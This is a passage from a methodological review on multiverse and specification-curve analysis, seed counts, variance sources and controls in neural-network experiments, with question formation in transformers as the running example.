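Multiplying the options gives 180 combinations. Steegen and colleagues dropped 60 because they were inconsistent, for example using a woman's reported cycle length for one decision and her calculated cycle length for another. Of the remaining 120, seven gave a significant result. In a second study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result.

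Steegen and colleagues then arranged the p values in a grid to see which decisions mattered. For one outcome in the second study, women's views on social issues, the effect was almost always significant when women who were dating counted as single and almost never when they counted as being in relationships. They therefore recommend rewording the ambiguous question on the form, which would remove the decision and reduce the first study's 120 combinations to 40. The equivalent in a network experiment is to fix a flawed test set, such as the German passives with the wrong case endings, instead of averaging over the flawed and corrected versions.

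### Sorting the results and testing them together

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, added a way to test all the specifications at once. Their main example is a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They listed the reasonable specifications, leaving out invalid and redundant ones. Options for outliers, control variables, the measure of femininity and the statistical model gave 1,728.
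2. They estimated the effect under each one, sorted the estimates from lowest to highest and plotted them as a curve. Marks below each point show which choices produced it.
3. They tested whether the curve as a whole could have arisen by chance.

The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, and 37 of the 1,728 specifications were significant. Comparing 37 with the 86 expected by chance (5% of 1,728) isn't a valid test, because the specifications all use the same storms and their results are correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which removes any real link between name and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the p value for the whole curve is 0.85.

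The evidence was much stronger in a second example, a field experiment in which job applications with distinctively Black names got fewer replies from employers. The effect was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and fewer than one in 500 shuffled datasets produced as many significant results. All 90 estimates also pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence because it happened in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets too. Similar analyses of the same data tend to agree even when there is no effect. For the same reason, scoring one set of trained networks in 20 ways provides much less evidence than training 20 sets of networks.

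### Bringing the method to machine learning

Testing a new specification on survey data takes seconds, but testing one on neural networks may require training a new model. Choices such as the learning rate also have infinitely many possible values. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) address both problems by training networks at a sample of settings and predicting the results at the rest. They use a surrogate, a statistical model (here a Gaussian process) that estimates the result at an untried setting from results at nearby settings and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

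They start with settings spread evenly over the range, fit the surrogate and then choose the next setting x* to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible:

x* = argmin_x ∫ σ²(p | results so far and x) dp

Here σ² is the surrogate's uncertainty at setting p, and the integral adds it up over the whole range. An ordinary tuner looks for the best score, so it spends most of its trials near the first good region it finds. In a small demonstration with a cancer classifier, tuning suggested there was a single good region, but exploring with the same number of trials revealed a long ridge of equally good settings.

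Bell and colleagues' first case study tested the claim that plain gradient descent with momentum beats Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with both optimizers, varying the learning rate and ε, a small constant in Adam that most people don't tune. Momentum did better across a broad middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and seemed to do better at the highest rates too, although the surrogate's predictions were less certain there. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimizers and ε almost none, even though two earlier replications had made the gap disappear by tuning ε. Both optimizers had the same learning rate at each setting, so the map doesn't show which is better when each uses its own best rate. They suspect that the choice of optimizer makes little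 difference with a suitable learning rate.

The second case study asked whether training with large batches makes networks generalize worse. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192 along with the learning rate, using three architectures and three image datasets. On two datasets, test accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and they found no consistent penalty for large batches. The evidence is thinner than for the optimizers. Of 224 runs, 124 failed or did not fit the training data well enough to count, and 22 of the other 100 came from a dataset on which no network learned anything useful. To test whether batch size and learning rate interact, they computed

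K = P(results | separate effects) / P(results | interacting effects)

and got 0.58, which favours an interaction by only about 1.7 to one. In the optimizer study, K was 2,635, strong evidence that learning rate and ε act separately.

### Recent uses on language models

Later studies have mostly applied the idea to evaluation, keeping the model fixed and changing only the test or the analysis. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares ways of getting an answer from a model, such as letting it write freely, using the probabilities it assigns to the options or asking it for ratings. On a task about implied meaning, the results depended on the method, both within one model and between models.

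*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used specification curves to test whether the software wrapped around a language model changes its scores on safety benchmarks. One design, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and then combines the answers. Map-reduce lowered safety scores by 7.3 points, and the drop was significant in all 18 main specifications. In another design, a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer. Pooled over six models, this design lowered safety scores by 0.8 points, too little to matter by the study's own standard. But in a wider curve of 384 specifications, covering five of the models, 74% showed a significant improvement. A paper that used only one specification could have reported that this second design reduces safety, improves it or has no real effect.

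The choice of answer key can also change a comparison. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, rescored the same saved predictions from two systems that extract facts from documents, and measured how much worse each system does when a fact is spread over several sentences. One system's gap was 0.031 larger than the other's with the original key and 0.005 smaller with an officially corrected key, though the second difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Changing how the systems set their decision threshold caused ten of the 13 reversals they recorded.

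Rescoring saved answers takes little compute, but claims about inductive bias also depend on choices made before and during training. Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of which rule a network learns.

### Sixty-four specifications for one claim

Consider the claim that transformers prefer the linear rule in question formation. Five choices from the published experiments are enough to show how the method would work:

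| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| When to judge | Early stopping; 300,000 steps or more |
| What the network must predict | Only the question; every word |
| Depth | 1–3, 4–6, 7–11, or 12 or more layers |
| Copied sentences | The usual mixture; 1% with a clause inside the subject |
| Score | First word; whole sentence |

This gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 specifications, all internally consistent. The answer for each is the rule that scores higher. The next table covers the 16 that use the usual mixture and the first word. "Unclear" means that researchers trained such networks but the results didn't clearly favor either rule. "Unrun" means that none of the studies discussed here covers the case.

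| Layers | Early stopping, question only | Early stopping, every word | Long training, question only | Long training, every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Linear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4–6 | Unrun | Studies disagree | Unclear | Hierarchical |
| 7–11 | Unrun | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 12 or more | Unclear | Unrun | Unclear | Unrun |

The "linear" entry comes from Petty and Frank's three-layer networks and Mueller and colleagues' one-layer networks. The "hierarchical" entry comes from Murty and colleagues and from Ahuja and colleagues. Murty and colleagues tried five depths from 2 to 10 layers and got the best results at an intermediate depth, which is in the table's second row. Their shallower and deeper networks often failed to learn the hierarchical rule, but did not necessarily follow the linear one. For long training on the question alone, Ahuja and colleagues'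 averages were 60% or lower at depths from 2 to 16 layers, so they could be above or below 50%. Mueller and colleagues' 12-layer networks did not clearly follow either rule.

Of the 16 specifications with the usual mixture and whole-sentence scoring, only one has a clear answer. In that one, DuSell and Cotterell's five-layer transformer, trained on every word with early stopping, favoured the linear rule. Two are unclear because Mueller and colleagues' 12-layer networks produced hardly any correct questions. The other 13 have no result, although for some the networks were trained and only the score is missing.

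Qin and colleagues report the only result for the 32 specifications in which 1% of the copies have a clause inside the subject. Their six-layer networks, trained on every word for 300,000 steps, followed the linear rule.

In all, three specifications give the linear rule, one gives the hierarchical rule, one has conflicting results, 11 are unclear and 48 are unrun. It would be a mistake to read this as three to one for the linear rule, because researchers did not pick those cases at random. Comparing specifications that differ in a single choice is more informative:

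- Longer training moved Murty and colleagues' average from about 34% to about 92% in the same runs.
- Scoring the whole sentence instead of the first word reversed the preference of DuSell and Cotterell's networks, again in the same runs.
- Changing the copied sentences reversed the outcome in Qin and colleagues' six-layer networks, with everything else fixed.

Each of these three choices can flip the answer on its own. Scores are lower under some objectives and depths, but the evidence doesn't show a clear switch to the linear rule. The claim as worded is therefore too broad. The published evidence is consistent with a narrower claim, that small transformers trained to produce only the question, and stopped early, follow the linear rule.

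### Seeds inside each specification

Each of the 64 cells covers many possible runs, one per seed, and an average can hide how they differ. On one data mixture, Zhao and colleagues' three-layer transformers clustered near 70%, while their six-layer ones split between 0% and 100%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had reached 100%, the two depths would have the same average, and a grid of averages would show no difference between them. Each cell should therefore show every run's score, or at least the success probability next to the average.

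Seeds can also make a choice look important when it isn't. Suppose that every specification had the same success probability, 60%, and that researchers trained five separate networks for each and reported the majority. A majority would be hierarchical with a probability of

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so about 20 of the 64 cells would come out linear by luck alone. Before crediting a flip to a choice, researchers have to check that it is larger than the differences between seeds.

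The test that Simonsohn and colleagues proposed can do this for a whole grid. To compare transformers with LSTMs, one would shuffle the architecture labels among runs trained with the same objective, depth and data, recompute all 64 differences, and repeat many times. Each run's early, late, first-word and whole-sentence scores must stay together because they describe the same network. A claim about transformers alone has no labels to shuffle, so one could instead toss a coin for each run to decide whether to swap its hierarchical and linear scores. This shows what the curve would look like if neither rule had an advantage.

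Bell and colleagues trained one network per setting and assumed that random variation was equally large at every setting. This assumption is poor for outcomes that form two clusters, because their spread depends on the success probability. Bell and colleagues suggest estimating the variation separately at each setting, which would also help researchers decide whether to repeat an old setting or try a new one next.

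### Whether the list is just another choice

Researchers still have to decide which options go on the list, and they could choose a list that gives the answer they want. Steegen and colleagues accept that the method is subjective but think a single analysis is more misleading. Bell and colleagues argue that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a point, and that a published list lets critics add whatever is missing. Simonsohn and colleagues argue that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses unnoticed than to select one, and suggest committing to the list in advance.

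The results in the grid above disagree only for five- or six-layer networks judged early and trained on every word, where Murty and colleagues' average is about 34% and DuSell and Cotterell's figure is 65%. DuSell and Cotterell's networks had only about 200,000 parameters, but the list of choices leaves out network width. The disagreement makes this omission noticeable, and testing two widths would double the grid to 128 combinations. An analysis may also vary only some of the choices on its list. Gringras wrote down 29 choices in advance, but varied three in the main curve and nine in the wider one.

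### Unequal specifications

A more serious objection is that some specifications are worse than others. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that bad options multiply quickly. Five two-way choices give 32 specifications. If only one option in each choice is right, just one of the 32 (3%) is sound, and a summary of them all mostly describes flawed analyses.

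One study simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation raised depression, with a true effect of 0.20. Combining every measure of inflammation, every set of control variables and every rule for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. Their median effect was 0.01, so an analyst would have concluded that inflammation had no effect. The researchers then kept only the options they could justify, such as combining several blood markers because a single marker is unreliable. The six remaining specifications all found a significant effect between 0.14 and 0.16, close to what the imperfect markers allow.

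But choosing those six specifications depended on knowing how fatigue relates to inflammation and depression. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, as they did in the simulation, controlling for it distorts the estimate. If inflammation leads to depression through fatigue, an analyst looking for the direct effect should control for it. The second assumption gave six other specifications with effects near zero, and the data could not show which assumption was right. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort choices into three types. They recommend putting interchangeable options in one multiverse, dropping inferior ones, and analysing the alternatives separately when researchers can't tell whether they are interchangeable.

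For question formation, this splits the 64 specifications into smaller sets. If the claim concerns the rule a network finally settles on, early stopping is an inferior test and should be dropped. If it concerns learning within a limited budget, early stopping may be the right choice. The copied sentences change what the training data give evidence for, so the two mixtures test different claims and need separate grids. First-word and whole-sentence scores also measure different things. With long training on every word, the usual mixture and first-word scoring, only the four depths still vary. One depth gives a hierarchical result, two give unclear results and one has not been run, so no published result on this narrower question favours the linear rule.

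Researchers who prune specifications may find reasons to drop one after seeing its result. To guard against this, Del Giudice and Gangestad say researchers must justify each decision in detail, with evidence or theory. Steegen and colleagues would keep every plausible specification, not only the most plausible ones. Researchers can satisfy both positions by publishing the full grid and marking the part they consider sound, so that readers who disagree can use the rest.

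### The cost

Testing 64 specifications with 50 seeds each takes 800 training runs, compared with 3,200 if each specification were trained separately. Only the objective, the depth and the data need new runs, which makes 16 training set-ups. A long run passes the early-stopping point, so one can save the network there and again at the end, then score each saved network both ways. Adding choices that need no retraining takes almost no extra compute.

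When the grid is still too large, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random subset. A surrogate like Bell and colleagues' saves the most computing where results change smoothly, as they do with the learning rate, and less for either-or choices such as the objective. Their entire project took 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about $775. They answer the objection that this is too much computing by arguing that researchers already use much of it on trial and error they never report, and that any computing spent on results that don't hold up is wasted.

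This kind of analysis is also starting to take less human labour. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reproduced the main estimate of each of 324 finance papers, then built and ran a grid of alternative analyses. One agent fixed the grid before any agent estimated an alternative, to stop the agents from choosing analyses by their results. The grids reanalysed existing data, so for neural networks the same approach would save researchers' time but not the compute needed for training.

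## How many seeds and what controls a comparison needs

The cost estimate for the 64-specification grid assumed 50 seeds per specification, but some comparisons need far fewer and others need hundreds. The number depends on whether runs split into successes and failures or spread around an average, and on the smallest difference the comparison needs to detect.

### Counting successes and failures

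Suppose that n runs of an architecture all fail to learn the hierarchical rule. If each run succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on p:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all of them failures | Success probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

An architecture that fails in all five runs might still succeed almost half the time. Similarly, a single successful run shows only that the success probability is probably above 5%.

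Comparing two architectures takes more runs. By the normal approximation, the number needed for each is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the success probabilities and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference four times out of five.

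| Success probabilities | Runs per architecture |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 |
| 55% and 45% | 392 |

Ahuja and colleagues and DuSell and Cotterell trained five networks per condition. With five runs each, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p value of 0.21 for four successes against one. The p value drops below 0.05 only when the split is at least as lopsided as five against one or four against none, and those two splits fall just below it.

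Researchers also have to decide what counts as a success before they see the scores. For question formation, one could call a run hierarchical if it scores 90% or more on the generalization set, linear if it scores 10% or less, and neither if it scores in between. The middle category keeps a network from counting as evidence for a rule it follows only on some sentences.

### What an average hides

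Most papers summarize repeated runs by their mean and standard deviation, which can mislead. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained a model to click on-screen buttons, and five runs of the same recipe scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The summary of 0.53 ± 0.35 suggests a typical score of about one half, but no run came within 0.2 of that. Two standard deviations either side of the mean gives a range from −0.17 to 1.23, although scores can only lie between 0 and 1.

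For outcomes like these, a paper should plot every run and give the share of successes with an interval. Wilson's method, which stays accurate for shares near 0% or 100%, gives a 95% interval of 39% to 78% for 12 successes in 20 runs and 46% to 72% for 30 in 50. Hartigan's dip test checks whether the scores form more than one cluster. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the observed scores and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. If the gap is larger than chance would produce, there is probably more than one cluster. The test has little power with five or ten runs and can miss a small cluster, such as two failures in 50, so the plot is still necessary.

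The mean and standard deviation summarize results across seeds well when the scores form a single cluster. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained an image classifier with 10,000 seeds. The scores had a single peak, with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best and worst seeds still differed by 1.82 points, which Picard notes is enough to look like a publishable improvement.

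### Where the variance comes from

A seed usually controls several sources of randomness at once. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues separated these sources on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks with BERT. They varied one source at a time with 200 seeds while holding the others fixed, and repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods.

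Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. The hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as the initial weights, even though each search had up to 200 trials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a separate study of 2,100 fine-tuned BERT models in which initial weights and data order also contributed similar amounts. These results are for ordinary test accuracy. Initial weights and data order may matter much more when two rules compete, as in the parentheses task, where changing either one could move a network's score by over 90 points.

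Holding a source fixed may seem to make a comparison more precise, but it makes the runs resemble each other. If ρ is the average correlation between runs that share a fixed source, and σ² is the variance of one run, the variance of the mean of k runs is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²

As the number of runs k grows, the variance of their mean approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.2, even a thousand runs give an estimate only about as precise as five independent runs would. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, runs that varied only the initial weights never gave a more precise estimate than about two fully independent runs, however many were trained. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search raised the equivalent number of independent runs to between 2 and 100, depending on the task. Training 100 runs this way took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when the search was repeated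 for every run.

The largest of these sources, the training data, is easy to vary in question formation because a program generates the sentences from a grammar. Each seed can have its own set of 100,000 examples with almost no extra compute, though most studies reused one set. Tuning takes much more compute. With ten trials per search, 50 seeds need 60 runs if they share one search and 550 if each has its own. Five searches with ten seeds each need 100 runs, which is a reasonable compromise.

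Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend comparing methods by the probability that a run of A beats a run of B. They suggest calling A better if this probability is reliably above 50% and plausibly at least 75%. In simulations with 50 runs per method, their test missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. When results cluster at 0% and 100%, many pairs tie, so the measure needs an adjustment. If A succeeds in 80% of runs and B in 40%, A beats B in 48% of pairs and ties in 44%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 70%, just short of their 75% threshold, although most researchers would consider the difference large.

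### Seeds, test items and evaluation noise

More seeds can't make up for too few test items, and more test items can't make up for too few seeds. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the two separately. The task came from XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. An agent that sees only the cells in front of it has to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps. Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM agent and a multilayer perceptron without memory on the same 30 seeds, tested every agent on 64 maps, and replayed each one three more times with different random choices of action. In this design, the variance of an architecture's average score is

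σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_seed×map / (n_s n_m) + σ²_noise / (n_s n_m n_r) + σ²_map / n_m

where n_s is the number of seeds, n_m the number of maps and n_r the number of times each agent plays each map. The second term covers maps that some seeds find easier than others do. The last term matters only for claims about maps outside the test set, because two architectures tested on the same maps share it.

The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the perceptron in 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. From the variances, Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many paired seeds it takes to detect a gap with 80% power, using either the success rate or a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task:

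| True gap | Seeds needed, success rate | Seeds needed, yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

The success-or-failure verdict needs so many seeds because 76% of its variance is evaluation noise. Replaying the same trained agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. Sorting runs into successes and failures therefore makes sense only when the scores form clear clusters. When the scores spread around one value, a cut-off discards information and classifies borderline runs by chance.

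In a grammar experiment, test sentences take the place of maps. The noise term is zero if the network always gives its most probable answer. For the BERT networks on swapped subjects and objects, independent errors could account for less than 1% of the variance between seeds, so only more seeds would help. When the test set is small, adding test items can help more than adding seeds. Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why* that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500.

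The last term corresponds to the kinds of task in the test. An experimenter who wants to make a claim about hierarchical rules in general, but tests only question formation and tense reinflection, has only two kinds of task, and adding seeds doesn't shrink this term. In the grid world, estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the fixed test maps and 178 for maps in general.

An interaction between architecture and recipe is a difference between two differences, so it depends on four averages. Detecting one also takes four times as many runs as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because it needs twice as many runs per combination and there are four combinations instead of two. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which studies how to pay contributors for improving AI systems step by step, tried to measure interactions between such improvements, and the one test it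 had fixed in advance failed.

### Paired seeds, a written plan and controls

Pairing means training both architectures on the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. The variance of the difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

so pairing helps if the shared elements push both scores the same way. Two architectures can share a data sample and an order of examples but not initial weights, because their weights have different shapes. In the grid world the scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, which would give unpaired differences a standard deviation of 12.0. The published seed counts imply about 11.6 for the paired ones, so pairing saved very little. It costs nothing, though, and it should help more when the two conditions share an architecture.

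Reveron-Fonseca wrote the plan before any run started. It fixed the two architectures, the training budget, the number of replays and the seeds, three from a pilot study and 27 from a random generator. For question formation, a plan should also fix the in-distribution accuracy a run must reach to be included, when to test, and the score that counts as following a rule. It should state whether researchers may add seeds later, because testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of seeds and stopping at the first significant result produces a false positive about 14% of the time.

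A plan should also name the smallest difference that would support the claim. The LSTM's lead looked like the value of memory, but the LSTM had almost four times as many parameters, and it could count steps. Counting is useful because the episodes end after 32 steps and the reward for success shrinks with time. Reveron-Fonseca decided in advance that the LSTM had to beat a memory-free network of its own size, which received the time step as an extra input, by at least 15 points. These are the success rates on new maps, with 10 or 20 seeds per agent:

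| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% |
| The same, with the time step as an input | 91.5% |
| Perceptron of the LSTM's size | 65.1% |
| The same, with the time step as an input | 91.7% |

The LSTM beat the informed perceptron by 3.3 points. This lead was statistically significant (p = 0.041 after correction), but the plan required 15 points, so the memory hypothesis was not supported. Knowing the time step accounted for most of the original gap. Reveron-Fonseca added two of the controls after seeing earlier results and labelled them exploratory. These were the perceptron without the time step and the LSTM that received the time step but had its memory erased.

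In grammar experiments, the same kind of control separates the effect of the information a network receives from the effect of its design. For example, McCoy and colleagues gave an ordinary GRU the parse that their tree-structured network had received. Another useful control is to train each architecture on data that clearly follow one rule, and then on data that clearly follow the other, to see whether it is unable to learn a rule or only favors the other one.

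All 188 runs took about 30 hours on one laptop processor. For networks this small, computing time is no reason to leave out extra seeds and controls.

### When one seed is enough

Two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. If results vary across runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs has standard deviation √2 · σ, so a gap between single runs has to exceed 1.96 · √2 · σ, or 2.77σ, to pass a 5% test. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses this threshold to decide whether two systems trained once each differ. *AutoScientists* (2026), in which teams of AI agents run experiments and keep the changes that help, instead accepts gains above 2σ at once and repeats smaller ones with a second seed. If the current best version has also been run only once, about 8% of useless changes would pass the 2σ threshold.

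Either rule requires a value for σ, which researchers get from a noise-floor experiment, rerunning an unchanged recipe with new seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and at first compared training recipes by single runs. When they repeated one recipe with three seeds, they got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) with 90% power, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Neither was within their budget.

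Each measure has its own noise floor. In the same three runs, the models always reasoned in Greek, so one seed would have been enough to show that fine-tuning changed the language of reasoning.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ. These are the 95% limits on the true value, as multiples of the estimate, if scores follow a bell curve:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
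| 6 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The number of seeds needed grows with the variance σ², so detecting Kirouane and Petrocheilos's largest effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds. Ten runs are a sensible minimum for estimating the noise floor.

The noise floor also covers only the sources of randomness that varied between runs. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a model with 5.5 million parameters from five sets of initial weights and got a perplexity of 13.85 ± 0.046, but the data order was the same each time, so the full run-to-run variation is probably larger. A noise floor measured at one training set size may not hold at another. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) distinguishes between methods whose variance falls smoothly as the training set grows and methods whose variance rises again at some sizes.

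One seed per condition is defensible if the differences between conditions are much larger than the variation between seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested variants of sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into separate features. The same variant scored best with all three seeds on only 9 of 34 measures, and on another 9 a different variant scored best with each seed. The paper also compared designs that differed much more and were trained on five times as much data. It used one seed for that comparison and described this as broadly sufficient. A single run is also enough to show that an architecture can learn a rule.

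Neither threshold works when scores fall into two clusters. If an architecture succeeds half the time, its scores might have a standard deviation of 50 points, so 2.77σ would be more than the whole scale. The remedy is to count successes over many runs, because the result of any one run depends on chance.

### Choosing settings without choosing the rule

Csordás and colleagues want a separate validation set for generalization, which would provide a more useful score for tuning than in-distribution accuracy. They suggest making the final test set harder than the validation set. For length, the validation set could contain moderately long inputs and the test set longer ones. For other kinds of generalization, they suggest using several datasets that pose the same problem, some for development and the rest for testing.

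Such a set protects the test set, but it biases tuning towards whichever rule its answers follow, as it would bias the choice of stopping point. Testing on new sentences doesn't remove this bias, because the settings already favour that rule.

One solution is to score every tuning trial for both rules, keep the best setting for each, and retrain both settings with new seeds. If an architecture ends up with whichever rule researchers tuned for, the settings determine the rule. If it stays linear even after tuning for the hierarchical rule, that is much better evidence of a bias toward the linear rule. The search takes no more compute, because each trial yields both scores, and only the number of final runs doubles. Alternatively, researchers could tune on in-distribution loss and run every setting that comes close to the best.

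The final runs need new seeds because the best setting from tuning probably won partly by luck. If ten settings are equally good and each gets one run, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Picard suspects that ordinary trial and error is an unintended search for lucky seeds. Reveron-Fonseca chose learning rates using three seeds and did not use those seeds in any evaluation. The final test used 64 maps that no agent had seen, and the software blocked anyone from reopening them with a changed analysis.

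### Models too large to retrain

Few groups can pre-train a large language model even twice, let alone 23 times. They can get more runs by resetting part of a trained model and training it further, as Zhao and colleagues did. Such runs start with mostly the same weights, as did Picard's 50 runs on ImageNet, which all used one pre-trained network with a new output layer. Those 50 scores were within about half a point of each other, and Picard expected more variation from networks trained from scratch. Yang and Park's map experiment supports this, because the pre-training seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. The reset model may also be weaker than the original. For example, Zhao and colleagues' extra training did not fully restore their model's score on the exam.

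Resetting can therefore show that a model's outcomes split into clusters, but it can't rule this out. If 80 reset runs all follow the linear rule, that may be because the shared layers already favoured it.

Small models are the other substitute. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a transformer with 51 million parameters from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text. All six learned the task, but each used different attention heads. Xu judged it prohibitively expensive to repeat this with a billion or more parameters, and instead examined single runs of larger models for induction, which is copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In each model, a group of three to six heads was necessary for induction. Small models can thus show which kinds of conclusion survive a change of seed. For a large model, it is safer to claim that a few heads perform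 a task than to claim that particular heads do.

Success probabilities transfer less well because they change with size, sometimes abruptly, as in the jump Zhao and colleagues found between two and three layers. Researchers should estimate them at several sizes and treat any extrapolation as a guess. They can also use existing sets of models trained with several seeds, such as PolyPythias. For the largest models, it is often better to claim only that the model tested follows the hierarchical rule, because one run isn't enough to support the same claim about models of its kind.

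### A checklist

1. Write down the seeds, the entry requirement, the score that counts as following a rule, the testing times and the smallest difference that matters. This takes no computing.
2. Check that each architecture can learn each rule from unambiguous data, with a few runs per rule.
3. Rerun the baseline recipe at least ten times and plot the scores.
4. If they form clusters, plan for 23 runs per architecture to separate success rates of 80% and 40%, and 62 for 90% and 70%. If they form one cluster, calculate the number from its standard deviation.
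5. Give every seed new initial weights, a new data order and a new data sample, and use the same data for each architecture. This adds no runs.
6. Repeat the tuning search several times, in both directions if it uses disambiguating examples, and use new seeds for the final runs.
7. Add one set of runs for every other difference between the architectures, such as size or extra information.
8. Open the final test set once.
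9. Publish every run's score, and the share of successes with its interval.
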